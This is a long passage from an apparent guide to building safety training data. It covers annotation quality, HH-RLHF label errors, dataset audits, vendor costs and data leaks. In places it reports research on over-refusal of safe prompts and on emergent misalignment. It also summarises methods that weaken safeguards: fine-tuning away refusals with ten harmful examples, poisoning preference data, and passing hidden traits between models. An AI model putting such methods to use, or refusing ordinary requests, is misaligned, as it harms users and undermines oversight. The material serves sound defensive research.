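Collecting labels in batches also leaves time to check them before they are used. In its 2019 project, OpenAI initially collected labels continuously while the model trained, and Scale had to adapt its quality checks to return answers very quickly. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. OpenAI sometimes noticed a fall in quality only well after training had ended. Its researchers concluded that they should collect a batch, train on it, and then collect the next one using the new model.

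### Reading everything, or hardly anything

Sampling works for labels because the reward model learns from thousands of them and one mistake does limited damage. A demonstration is text that the model will imitate, so the case for reading every one is stronger. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta had a team of skilled content managers review annotations by hand. They approved those that were consistent with the conversation so far, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and broke none of Meta's safety guidelines. If an answer needed only small changes to its grammar, structure or style, the reviewer made them and approved it. Reviewers rejected answers that needed major changes and wrote feedback.

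Reviewing at this level is practical for a small set. If each answer took five minutes, the example team would need about 170 hours to review its 2,000 demonstrations. Reviewing the 20,000 pairs at one minute each would take about another 330 hours, so most teams review only a sample of their pairs.

Letting reviewers edit answers saves good ones from rejection over a misplaced comma, but it can also hide recurring faults. If a reviewer fixes the same fault in forty answers without telling the annotator, the annotator will keep making it. The team should keep the original alongside the edited version and count the changes for each annotator. None of Meta's four criteria covers whether an answer is true, so a reviewer who doesn't know the correct interval between two doses of a painkiller could approve a fluent reply that gives the wrong one.

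Anthropic did far less checking in its 2022 project. It spot-checked workers' writing, banned a small number of people whose data was very poor, and left out any comparison for which the worker had chosen the weakest available preference. This is an easy way to remove near-ties, but it also discards pairs from which a model might learn fine distinctions.

Bai and colleagues calculated the figure of about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers after the fact, on about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone could move it by about 5 points in either direction. They also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Even 68% agreement would be low. Yet their largest preference model, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers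 did, apparently because training had averaged out some of the individual mistakes.

### How wrong labels reach the reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to calculate what averaging can and can't do. Suppose that careful annotators would prefer the noise-log answer to the bare refusal 90% of the time. A reward model fitted to enough of their labels would score the noise log higher by

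ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 points.

Now suppose that random slips flip a quarter of the labels. The noise log keeps three-quarters of the votes it deserved and gains a quarter of those it didn't:

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70.

The fitted gap falls to ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 points. Random flips at any rate below 50% shrink the gap but still leave the better answer with the higher score.

The smaller gap matters in reinforcement learning, where the score is weighed against a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. If the SFT model gave both answers equally often and the penalty's strength β were 1, a fully trained model would favour the noise log by 9 to 1 with clean labels and by 7 to 3 with noisy ones. A developer could make up for this by lowering β to about 0.39, but that would also let the model drift further towards answers that the reward model overrates. And one setting can't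 correct noise that varies by subject. If annotators make more mistakes on self-harm than on insults, the model will learn the rule about self-harm more weakly.

More data can compensate for random label noise. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels halves the better answer's lead over chance, for example from 40 percentage points to 20, so a team needs roughly four times as many labels to detect the lead with the same confidence. In training data, a label on a new prompt may be worth more than a third label on an old one, since training averages over similar prompts. Repeated labels are more useful for test sets and gold items, where each answer has to be right.

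Consistent errors affect the reward model differently. Suppose that annotators choose the better answer 90% of the time on three-quarters of the subjects, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, where they misunderstand the rule. Overall, the better answer wins 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of the votes, the same share as with random flips, so a gold-item score averaged over all subjects would be the same in both cases. But in the misunderstood quarter, the reward model learns a gap of −2.20, a strong preference for the worse answer, and buying more labels from the same annotators would reinforce it.

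A team should sort labeling errors by subject and by direction, meaning whether annotators were too strict or too lenient. A random sample of 100 labels gives only about seven for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, and fewer for the rare ones, so the team should draw a minimum number from every category it cares about. Ten mistakes that all mark harmless questions about pets for refusal are far more worrying than ten that are a mix of too strict and too lenient.

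Bai and colleagues had not expected workers to check many facts, but they noticed that workers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though clicking a link is one of the easiest ways to catch a falsehood. Their preference model's worst mistakes on a separate test were also about honesty. It preferred misleading answers that sounded thorough to an admission of ignorance. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this failure, since people wrote the misleading answers and the model had trained only on machine-written ones. Annotators who reward a confident tone without checking the content would probably produce the same pattern.

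In 2019, annotators preferred summaries from OpenAI's trained model to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the original. Copied sentences are quick to check, so annotators who looked mainly for copying could work fast, and OpenAI failed to catch this. The annotators could defend their choices, because their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied summaries were usually accurate. More votes would not have exposed the problem, and gold items would not have either if the trusted annotators had the same habit.

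In the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, which made the error perfectly consistent. Annotators had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They later proposed that any annotator should be able to stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A button for reporting serious problems is easy to provide, and annotators are often the first people to see a model's new output.

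### Spam and answers written by chatbots

All these checks assume that people paid for their judgements actually give them. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents, a programme meant for experts in various fields had filled up with spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid and that some returned after Scale had removed them, using a VPN to disguise their location. A former manager recalled that Scale had once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, without enough people to track them down.

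A Scale spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the documents and interviews are good evidence that a lot of spam entered Scale's system but don't show how much of it reached Google or affected a model. Landymore also gives no figure for the share of submissions that chatbots wrote. This gives developers a reason to ask vendors how much work they remove and why, as well as how good the remaining work is.

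Some of Scale's reported countermeasures were crude. Memos called for refusing or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans shut out honest annotators and do little to stop someone with a VPN.

Any reviewer can easily catch gibberish, but chatbot text is harder to catch because it is fluent and follows instructions, so it could satisfy most of the criteria Meta gave its reviewers. It isn't necessarily bad training data, but a team that wants it can generate it for far less than an annotator's wage and know which model wrote it. The team loses most when annotators submit chatbot text for difficult safety questions, which it sends to people because it doesn't trust a model's answer.

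Chatbot use also undermines the other checks. Three annotators who paste the same pair into the same chatbot will tend to agree and to make the same mistakes, so the gain from voting disappears while kappa goes up. They may also do well on gold items, since those are mostly clear cases. A team could run its candidate gold items through popular chatbots, keep some that the chatbots get wrong but careful people get right, and look more closely at any annotator who repeatedly gives the chatbots' wrong answers. The team will need to replace these items often as models improve.

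Scale's supervisors were advised to check written answers with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect machine-written text. Such tools miss some machine-written text and wrongly flag some human writing. Suppose annotators submit 1,000 answers, 100 of them written by a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of the chatbot answers but also flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 80 chatbot answers and 45 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged answers would be human-written. At that rate, an honest annotator who writes 40 answers would have an 87% chance of being flagged at least once.

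A sensible team would therefore look at each annotator's whole record. With those error rates, an honest annotator can expect about 2 flags in 40 answers, and someone who pastes everything from a chatbot can expect about 32. If the detector's mistakes were independent of each other, fewer than one honest annotator in a thousand would get 8 or more flags. But the mistakes may well be related, because a detector that wrongly flags plain or formulaic writing will tend to flag the same writer repeatedly. Labelling instructions that ask for a neutral tone and a standard order encourage that style.

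So when the count is high, the team should start by talking to the annotator. She can explain how she reached an answer, or write another one on a call, which takes a few minutes. The team can also check whether the text appeared all at once, although people who draft in a word processor also paste their own work. The team should state in advance which tools it allows, since a spelling checker and a translation tool may both use a language model, and a person working in a second language may see nothing wrong with either.

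Vendors sometimes ban annotators by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, citing Business Insider, describes Scale documents that listed some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". A vendor should be able to tell a developer how annotators can appeal a ban, who hears appeals, and how often they succeed.

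## Auditing and reusing public datasets

A team that downloads a public dataset can't question an annotator about a strange label or send a batch back, as it could if it had bought the labels. It has only the file, its documentation and whatever other researchers have discovered since the release. The team also inherits decisions made for another purpose, so it should first find out what that purpose was.

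### Where public data comes from

| Origin | Example | Who wrote or judged it | Instructions behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted research tasks | FLAN | Google researchers wrapped more than 60 existing language datasets in instruction templates | Public templates; each original task had its own rules |
| Volunteers | OpenAssistant | About 13,500 people around the world wrote and rated conversations | Public guidelines for contributors |
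| A company's employees | Dolly | Databricks staff wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers | A list of task types, and a ban on using chatbots |
| User logs | WildChat | Users of a free chatbot wrote the prompts and ChatGPT answered | None, because nobody was labelling |
| Model output | Alpaca | An OpenAI model wrote 52,000 examples, starting from 175 written by people | The prompt given to the model |
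| Released preferences | HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowd workers compared model answers | "Harmful" left largely to the workers |
| Released preferences | PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a model labelled answers together | 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity |

Ma and colleagues treat InstructGPT as the turning point in this history. Before it, researchers mostly gathered existing language tasks and rewrote them as instructions. Later projects collected requests closer to what people ask an assistant, and soon had models write much of the data.

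Of the datasets in the table, only HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have safety as a main purpose. The others contain safety examples more or less by accident. WildChat, for instance, includes real requests for harmful things, along with whatever ChatGPT answered at the time.

Many newer datasets combine data from several sources. The Tülu 3 mixture includes real requests from WildChat and OpenAssistant, and Djuhera and colleagues report that its developers filled gaps in safety, maths and coding with prompts written by GPT-4o. A team should audit each part of such a mixture separately, since a bad subset may not be visible in an average over the whole.

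### Licences and provenance

The audit starts with checking the dataset's licence. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and that over 50% of the licences shown were wrong. The licence listed on a download page is therefore weak evidence, and the team should check the original release.

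Stanford released Alpaca for non-commercial use only, partly because OpenAI's terms barred people from using its models' output to build competitors. Databricks allows commercial use of Dolly. HH-RLHF has a permissive licence and PKU-SafeRLHF a non-commercial one, so a company that merges the two can't assume that the permissive terms cover the merged dataset. If a dataset includes user logs, the people who typed the prompts need to have agreed to their reuse. Ma and colleagues add that somebody has to remove personal information from the logs.

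A dataset's original documentation can warn against a use that the licence permits. Researchers often use HH-RLHF for SFT, although Anthropic's own page for the dataset warns against this because a model that imitates the answers is likely to become harmful.

### Duplicates and test questions

Next, the team removes repeated examples, both within each dataset and across them. Anthropic's provocation prompts show why checking across datasets is necessary. Ma and colleagues list them as the source of prompts for a Chinese project, MOSS, which had an OpenAI model write new answers. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) also took 2,000 training questions from Anthropic's collection. A team that combined such datasets might believe it had several independent sets of harmful requests when many came from the same group of workers.

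The overlap is worse when it includes the test set. Q-Harm, one of the tests Bianchi and colleagues used, consists of 100 questions sampled from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). A team that trains a model on HH-RLHF and reports its Q-Harm score may be testing the model on prompts it was trained on.

The Tülu 3 and SmolTalk teams both checked for overlap by looking for shared runs of words. This catches copies but misses paraphrases. Bianchi and colleagues had a model turn "How do I break into a house?" into "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", and the two share only three consecutive words. A team can catch such cases by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and reading the closest matches between its training and test prompts.

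### How many HH-RLHF labels are wrong?

The team then relabels a random sample under its own labelling instructions, without looking at the original labels. With 300 pairs and an error rate of 15%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. HH-RLHF has been checked this way more than most datasets, and published estimates of its error rate range from 15% to 39%, largely because researchers counted different things.

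The highest figure comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, flagged 38.97% of their 321,600 records. There are exactly twice as many records as training pairs, so they seem to have treated each answer as a separate item with a good or bad label. That would inflate the figure, because a poor answer that beat a worse one is correctly labeled as half of a pair but looks mislabeled on its own.

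*RLTHF* (2025) describes a simpler check. Researchers trained a reward model on all the labels, and it still scored the rejected answer higher in 25% of pairs. Reversing those labels before training an assistant raised its win rate against the SFT model from 51.0% to 55.7%. The reversals probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but a reward model also learns what most annotators preferred, so some of the 25% will be legitimate minority opinions.

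In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge randomly chosen pairs, each shown with a similar pair whose label seemed to contradict it. Gemini found fault with 14.9% of 1,490 training pairs and 18.4% of the test pairs. If all the faulted test labels were backwards, a perfect model would score only about 82%.

Even this estimate depends on which model judges the labels. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the work on the test set, and all three models agreed on only 48% of pairs. They differed mainly on how bad a label had to be to count as wrong. Of 191 errors that Gemini had confirmed, at least two of the three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. If the same proportions held for the random test sample, the error rate of 18.4% would fall to about 11% under a majority rule and 4% under unanimity.

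Much of the trouble may come from pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar answers than the other datasets its researchers compared. When they deliberately reversed some labels, the confidence of reward models trained on HH-RLHF fell faster than it did with most of the other datasets, which suggests that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

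### Finding the errors without reading everything

Random sampling estimates the error rate but is an inefficient way to find the bad labels. Song and colleagues search for pairs whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. Suppose that one annotator preferred an answer recommending a sedative for the barking dog, while annotators of similar prompts nearly always preferred a refusal. The method works as follows:

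1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Ask a language model which of the two answers people preferred, and record the probability it gives to the recorded label.
3. Show the model one neighbour with its label as an example, ask again, and repeat for the other neighbours.
4. Flag the pair if the neighbours change that probability far more than they do for nearby pairs.

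The sedative label might look plausible by itself, but much less so once the model has processed the neighbours. The method also flags labels to which the model gave a very low probability from the start. Scoring all 160,800 training pairs took under 10 hours on one graphics processor.

Gemini marked 32.4% of the flagged pairs as faulty, so someone who reads 100 of them should find about 32 bad labels, compared with 15 in a random 100. The search still misses most of the faulty pairs. At a rate of 14.9%, the training set contains about 24,000 of them, but Song and colleagues confirmed 3,873.

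They then reversed or deleted the confirmed errors and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the repaired data. Its accuracy on the original test rose only from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one full training run per version. The small gain is unsurprising because most of the errors remain and the test also has errors. On 142 test pairs with corrected labels, the repair raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Deleting every flagged pair without a judge's review raised it by 3.5 points, but also discarded 4,969 pairs that the judge had cleared.

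Searches of this kind can flag a rare prompt as inconsistent simply because it has no close neighbours. Song and colleagues exempted the most isolated prompts from deletion. A safety team should do the same, since its most useful examples are often unusual.

### Accurate labels on harmful answers

A model can learn unsafe behaviour even from correctly labelled data. PKU-SafeRLHF looks very clean by Pan and colleagues' measure, with only 1.44% of its records flagged. But in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify each answer in the dataset, and it rated 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. These results can both be right, because "chosen" means only that one answer was better than the other, and a pair of harmful answers can still be labelled correctly.

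The same judge rated 87.2% of HH-RLHF's rejected answers as safe. This is mostly not a concern, because nearly three-quarters of the dataset is about helpfulness, and an unhelpful answer, such as a bad soup recipe, can still be safe. Kumar and colleagues needed pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, so they had good reason to remove pairs whose rejected answer was safe. A team training a reward model for helpfulness should keep those pairs.

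The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has a more serious problem. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of its chosen conversations and sorted them into three groups:

| Chosen conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the assistant declines for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the assistant misunderstands, repeats the question or writes nonsense | 44.5% |
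| Harmful: the assistant complies or insults a group | 43.7% |

Only one researcher labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. But *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which describes a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, supports the same conclusion. It reports removing 903 of 2,307 harmlessness test pairs (39%) as toxic. The workers often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one, and they sensibly picked the useless one.

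Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the data: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose these models because none had been through much safety training. After training on the helpfulness part alone, the models refused almost nothing. With the harmlessness part added, they refused 44–63% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but also 16–34% of the safe ones. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers, often as part of a statement that it didn't understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for such phrases, so the refusal rates include some answers that only expressed confusion.

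Refusal rates also differed between groups. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those about young people. Words for some minorities appear more often in the harmlessness part, where workers were trying to provoke the model, so a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of harm. Removing every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms cut GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23% and OPT's from 26% to 21%, but Pythia's rose slightly.

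These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that HH-RLHF slightly improved Tülu 2's safety score, but the training differed. Chehbouni and colleagues first trained their models to imitate the chosen answers, which Anthropic warns against. Tülu 2 had already learned to refuse sensibly from other data and then trained only on the comparisons.

An audit should therefore count harmful compliance among the chosen answers, then check whether refusals are consistent by grouping near-identical requests and comparing their answers. If one answer gives the dose of an antihistamine for a dog and another refuses to give it for a different dog, the model will learn to base refusals on some difference in the wording of the prompts. A safety filter can delete good refusals, just as a quality filter can. Djuhera and colleagues ran a safety classifier on the Tülu 3 mixture and it labeled 97% as safe,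 but some of the other 3% may well be harmful requests paired with good refusals.

The team should also compare its copy with the original release and look for unexplained clusters of odd labels. *SAFER* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that tampering with well under 1% of preference data can corrupt a model.

### Ordinary data can weaken existing safeguards

Removing harmful examples doesn't guarantee that a dataset is safe to train on. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data, including Alpaca and Dolly, without trying to break their safeguards. After training on Alpaca, the share of test prompts that drew harmful answers rose from 5.5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to about 16% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. One likely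 explanation is that a model trained on thousands of examples in which the assistant always complies becomes more inclined to comply with any request.

Deliberately harmful data weakens a model's safety much faster. The same researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 3,000 question-and-answer examples from BeaverTails, varying the share labelled harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 35.2% of test questions when 10% of the examples were harmful, and to 40.9% when 30% were. Its helpfulness score hardly changed, falling from 0.511 with purely benign data to 0.504 with the most contaminated data, so a team that tests only helpfulness would not notice the harmful answers.

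They try to filter out harmful examples using the model's internal representation of each example. The filter finds the directions in which the examples differ most, which they expect harmful examples to dominate, and removes the examples that lie furthest along them. On the most contaminated set, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from 40.9% to 29.6%. Removing the same number of examples at random reduced it to 37.5%, so almost a third of the improvement came from training on less data.

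Choi and colleagues also tried perfect filtering by training only on examples that BeaverTails labels as benign. The model still gave harmful answers to 32.0% of the questions. Some of the "benign" labels may be wrong, and the model that judged the answers was also trained on BeaverTails. But the result is consistent with harmless examples also weakening safeguards, an effect that a filter for harmful content can't remove.

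Later work supports the general finding but casts doubt on precise figures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the training set-up could make a surprising difference to a model's safety score. A team that fine-tunes an already safe model should run the same safety test before and after, and repeat the training with a few random seeds before trusting a small change in the score.

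### How much safety data to add

The obvious remedy is to mix in some safety demonstrations. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues knew of no suitable public dataset, so they made one. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, mostly refusals, and reviewed them by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these question-answer pairs to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures.

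Without the safety data, LLaMA 7B answered 44 of 50 malicious instructions unsafely. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training mixture) were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general tests barely changed. With all 2,000 examples, or 9.1% of the mixture, the 7B model refused or otherwise mishandled more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds. With so few prompts, the true rate is uncertain by about 14 points, but it is clearly too high.

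The phrasing of the examples also mattered. Models whose safety training used harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to comply with harmful requests phrased as instructions. Mixing questions and instructions worked about as well as using instructions alone, and costs nothing extra.

Bianchi and colleagues never varied the amount of general data, so their results can't separate the effect of the share of safety examples from the effect of their number, and they don't justify a rule that safety data should stay below 5%. The content of the examples probably matters more than either. Safety prompts make up over a tenth of the Tülu 3 mixture, but one of its safety collections, WildJailbreak, includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with proper answers. Bianchi and colleagues' set consisted mostly of refusals, so the models had little chance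 to learn when not to refuse. The example team could make 500 of its 2,000 demonstrations harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how to calm a dog during fireworks.

More recent models can also be trained on public safety data without becoming much more cautious. Kumar and colleagues took versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safeguards other people had removed, and trained them on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Presenting the easy pairs first cut harmful answers on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 points compared with random order, and over-refusal stayed near zero. Training on three-quarters of the data in this order made the models as safe as training on all of it in random order. GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pairs and judged which answers were harmful, so some of the measured safety may reflect its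 particular criteria.

### When narrow mistakes spread

Bad examples in one subject can affect a model's behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

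The broad misbehaviour depended on the apparent intention behind the examples. It disappeared when the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. It was also weaker when they used only 500 different examples, and it varied a lot between models.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect later that year in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models as small as half a billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned.

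These experiments used narrow datasets made up almost entirely of bad examples, so they don't show that a few wrong answers among a million will corrupt a model. The danger is greater for a team that fine-tunes on a single specialised dataset, such as a public set of medical answers. A toxicity filter won't help much, because a confident recommendation of the wrong dose contains no toxic language. Someone who knows the subject has to check the answers. Any damage may be easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred good examples restored a misaligned model's behaviour.

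### Traits that pass through model-written data

Models trained on text from other models learn habits that are visible in that text. Bianchi and colleagues point out that assistants trained on shared ChatGPT conversations pick up some of ChatGPT's refusals. A team can find such habits by reading the data and remove the ones it doesn't want.

*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 study by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes how a model can pick up traits from training data even when a reader can't detect them there. The researchers told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on what remained. When they asked this second copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment passed between models in the same way,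 even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The trait generally transferred only when both models started from the same weights. When the two had different base models, the preference did not transfer through the numbers. This suggests that the trait lies in slight statistical patterns that only a model closely related to the one that generated the numbers picks up, rather than in what the numbers mean. Filtering the content is therefore not a reliable way to remove it.

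The team can, however, choose which model writes its data. It should record exactly which model wrote each synthetic subset, test that model for unwanted behaviour, and avoid training on a suspect model's output if that model shares a base with the team's own. This is a good reason to be wary of public data when nobody has named the model that wrote it. It is less of a reason to avoid Alpaca, since few teams today start from the OpenAI model that wrote it.

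### When no suitable dataset exists

Sometimes an audit finds no public dataset worth reusing. Developers of Japanese models faced this problem because most public safety data was in English. *LLM-jp* (2024) describes a project, started in May 2023, whose members worried that models trained mainly on English would neglect Japanese culture. They noted that Japanese had made up only 0.11% of GPT-3's training data. The project later set up a working group on safety.

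*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 1,800 questions with reference answers that people wrote specifically for Japanese users. Its risk categories come from English datasets, but the examples are new. Translating an English dataset would have been cheapest, but a translated answer may still cite American law or give the number of an American crisis line, and a translated dataset can't cover insults, scams and sensitive subjects specific to Japan.

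Fine-tuning a Japanese model on the set made its answers safer without making it less useful on general requests. The researchers used the questions to test 12 Japanese models, and later added English translations and notes on the questions to help people elsewhere build their own versions. The set is slightly smaller than the example team's order of 2,000 demonstrations, so a fairly small project could write safety data for one more language.

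## Cost, confidentiality and working conditions

Besides data quality, a team has to compare what each source costs, who will see the team's material, and how the source treats the people who do the work.

### A budget for the example project

Preference pairs are the example team's largest expense. If three annotators judge each of the 20,000 pairs and each judgement takes five minutes, the work takes 5,000 hours.

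The two pay rates that are easiest to find both come from the vendor Mercor. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report, Mercor puts average pay at $31 an hour for AI trainers in general, based on figures from the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed, and at $111 an hour for its own experts. At those rates, the pairs would cost $155,000 or $555,000.

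Vendors have a reason to quote high rates when they are recruiting, and independent figures are lower. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers. At that rate the pairs would cost $75,000. The survey also covered other kinds of data work, such as rating search results, so $15 is a low estimate for careful safety labelling in the United States.

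The table adds the other costs, using assumptions that the team should replace with its own.

| Work | Hours | At $15 | At $31 | At $111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judgements on each of 20,000 pairs | 5,000 | $75,000 | $155,000 | $555,000 |
| Writing 2,000 demonstrations, 30 minutes each | 1,000 | $15,000 | $31,000 | $111,000 |
| Paid screening of 100 candidates, two hours each | 200 | $3,000 | $6,200 | $22,200 |
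| Reviewing all demonstrations and a tenth of the pairs | 200 | $3,000 | $6,200 | $22,200 |
| Redoing a tenth of the judgements and demonstrations | 600 | $9,000 | $18,600 | $66,600 |
| Total pay | 7,000 | $105,000 | $217,000 | $777,000 |
| Price with a 37% vendor markup | | $144,000 | $297,000 | $1,064,000 |

Two published figures give a rough estimate of Mercor's markup on its contractors' pay. Bianet put Mercor's gross revenue in June 2026 at about $2 billion a year, or $5.5 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day. If both figures describe the same period, pay is about 73% of the price, which means a markup of about 37% on pay. The figures probably don't quite match, because Mercor was growing fast. Other vendors may charge more or less, so a team should ask for a quote that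 separates annotators' pay from the vendor's share.

The team can reduce its largest cost by asking two annotators first and a third only when they disagree. This doesn't change any majority vote, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If two annotators agree on 61% of pairs, as they did on harmlessness in BeaverTails, each pair needs an average of 2.39 judgements instead of 3. This saves about 1,000 hours, or $31,000 at the middle rate. The team would miss a few cases where only the third annotator objected, which it might have sent to an expert.

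It can also pay for experts only where the subject requires them. If a tenth of the pairs need a clinician or a lawyer at $111 an hour, three judgements on every pair cost $195,000, compared with $555,000 if experts judged them all.

Public data is free to download, but auditing it costs money. Three people relabelling 300 pairs need 75 hours in total, and checking 2,000 chosen answers for harmful compliance at two minutes each takes another 67. At $31 an hour, this work costs about $4,400. The audit also takes perhaps two weeks of an engineer's time to check for duplicates and test questions, and some of a lawyer's time to review the licence. Even so, it costs a small fraction of what a new dataset would. However, every dataset in a mixture needs its own audit, and the team may reject the data afterwards.

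### What a vendor learns about a developer

A vendor needs to see the developer's prompts and labelling instructions, and usually the model's answers. The prompts show what the product is for and, if customers wrote them, what customers want from it. The instructions show what the developer allows and forbids, including the exceptions. The answers show how good an unreleased model is, and a competitor could train on them.

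Orders for safety data reveal more about a model than most data orders do, because developers buy safety data where their models fail. If the example team orders 3,000 extra pairs about harming animals, the vendor can infer that the model still gives advice on how to do it, and an attacker who saw the order would know to try those requests first.

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running client projects through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and sometimes edit. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, summarises the findings from 85 documents. At least seven were confidential Google manuals describing faults in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, with instructions for contractors on how to address them. Scale had tried to disguise the client, but some files still carried Google's branding.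 Other documents covered Meta's standards for expressive speech and at least ten xAI projects, including one with 700 prompts for improving conversation.

Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't respond. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from its systems. The articles show that outsiders could read the files, but not that a competitor did.

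A few weeks earlier, Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead Meta's superintelligence work. Meta's rivals now had a supplier partly owned by a competitor. Reuters reported that Google and Microsoft were backing away, though neither confirmed it. OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months, so the investment can't have been why it started. Scale insisted that nothing had changed. Ticong describes no case of Meta seeing a rival's files, but a developer in that position has to rely on the vendor's internal barriers, which it can't easily inspect.

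### The Mercor breach

Some of Scale's former clients also bought data from Mercor, where the leak came through third-party software. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The infected versions were online for roughly 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The code collected passwords and access keys from any system that installed it.

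Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, noted that reports of stolen client datasets and project details were unconfirmed. The Next Web wrote that the breach may have exposed how several AI companies select and label data and plan training. If so, a single theft exposed information about several competitors because they used the same vendor.

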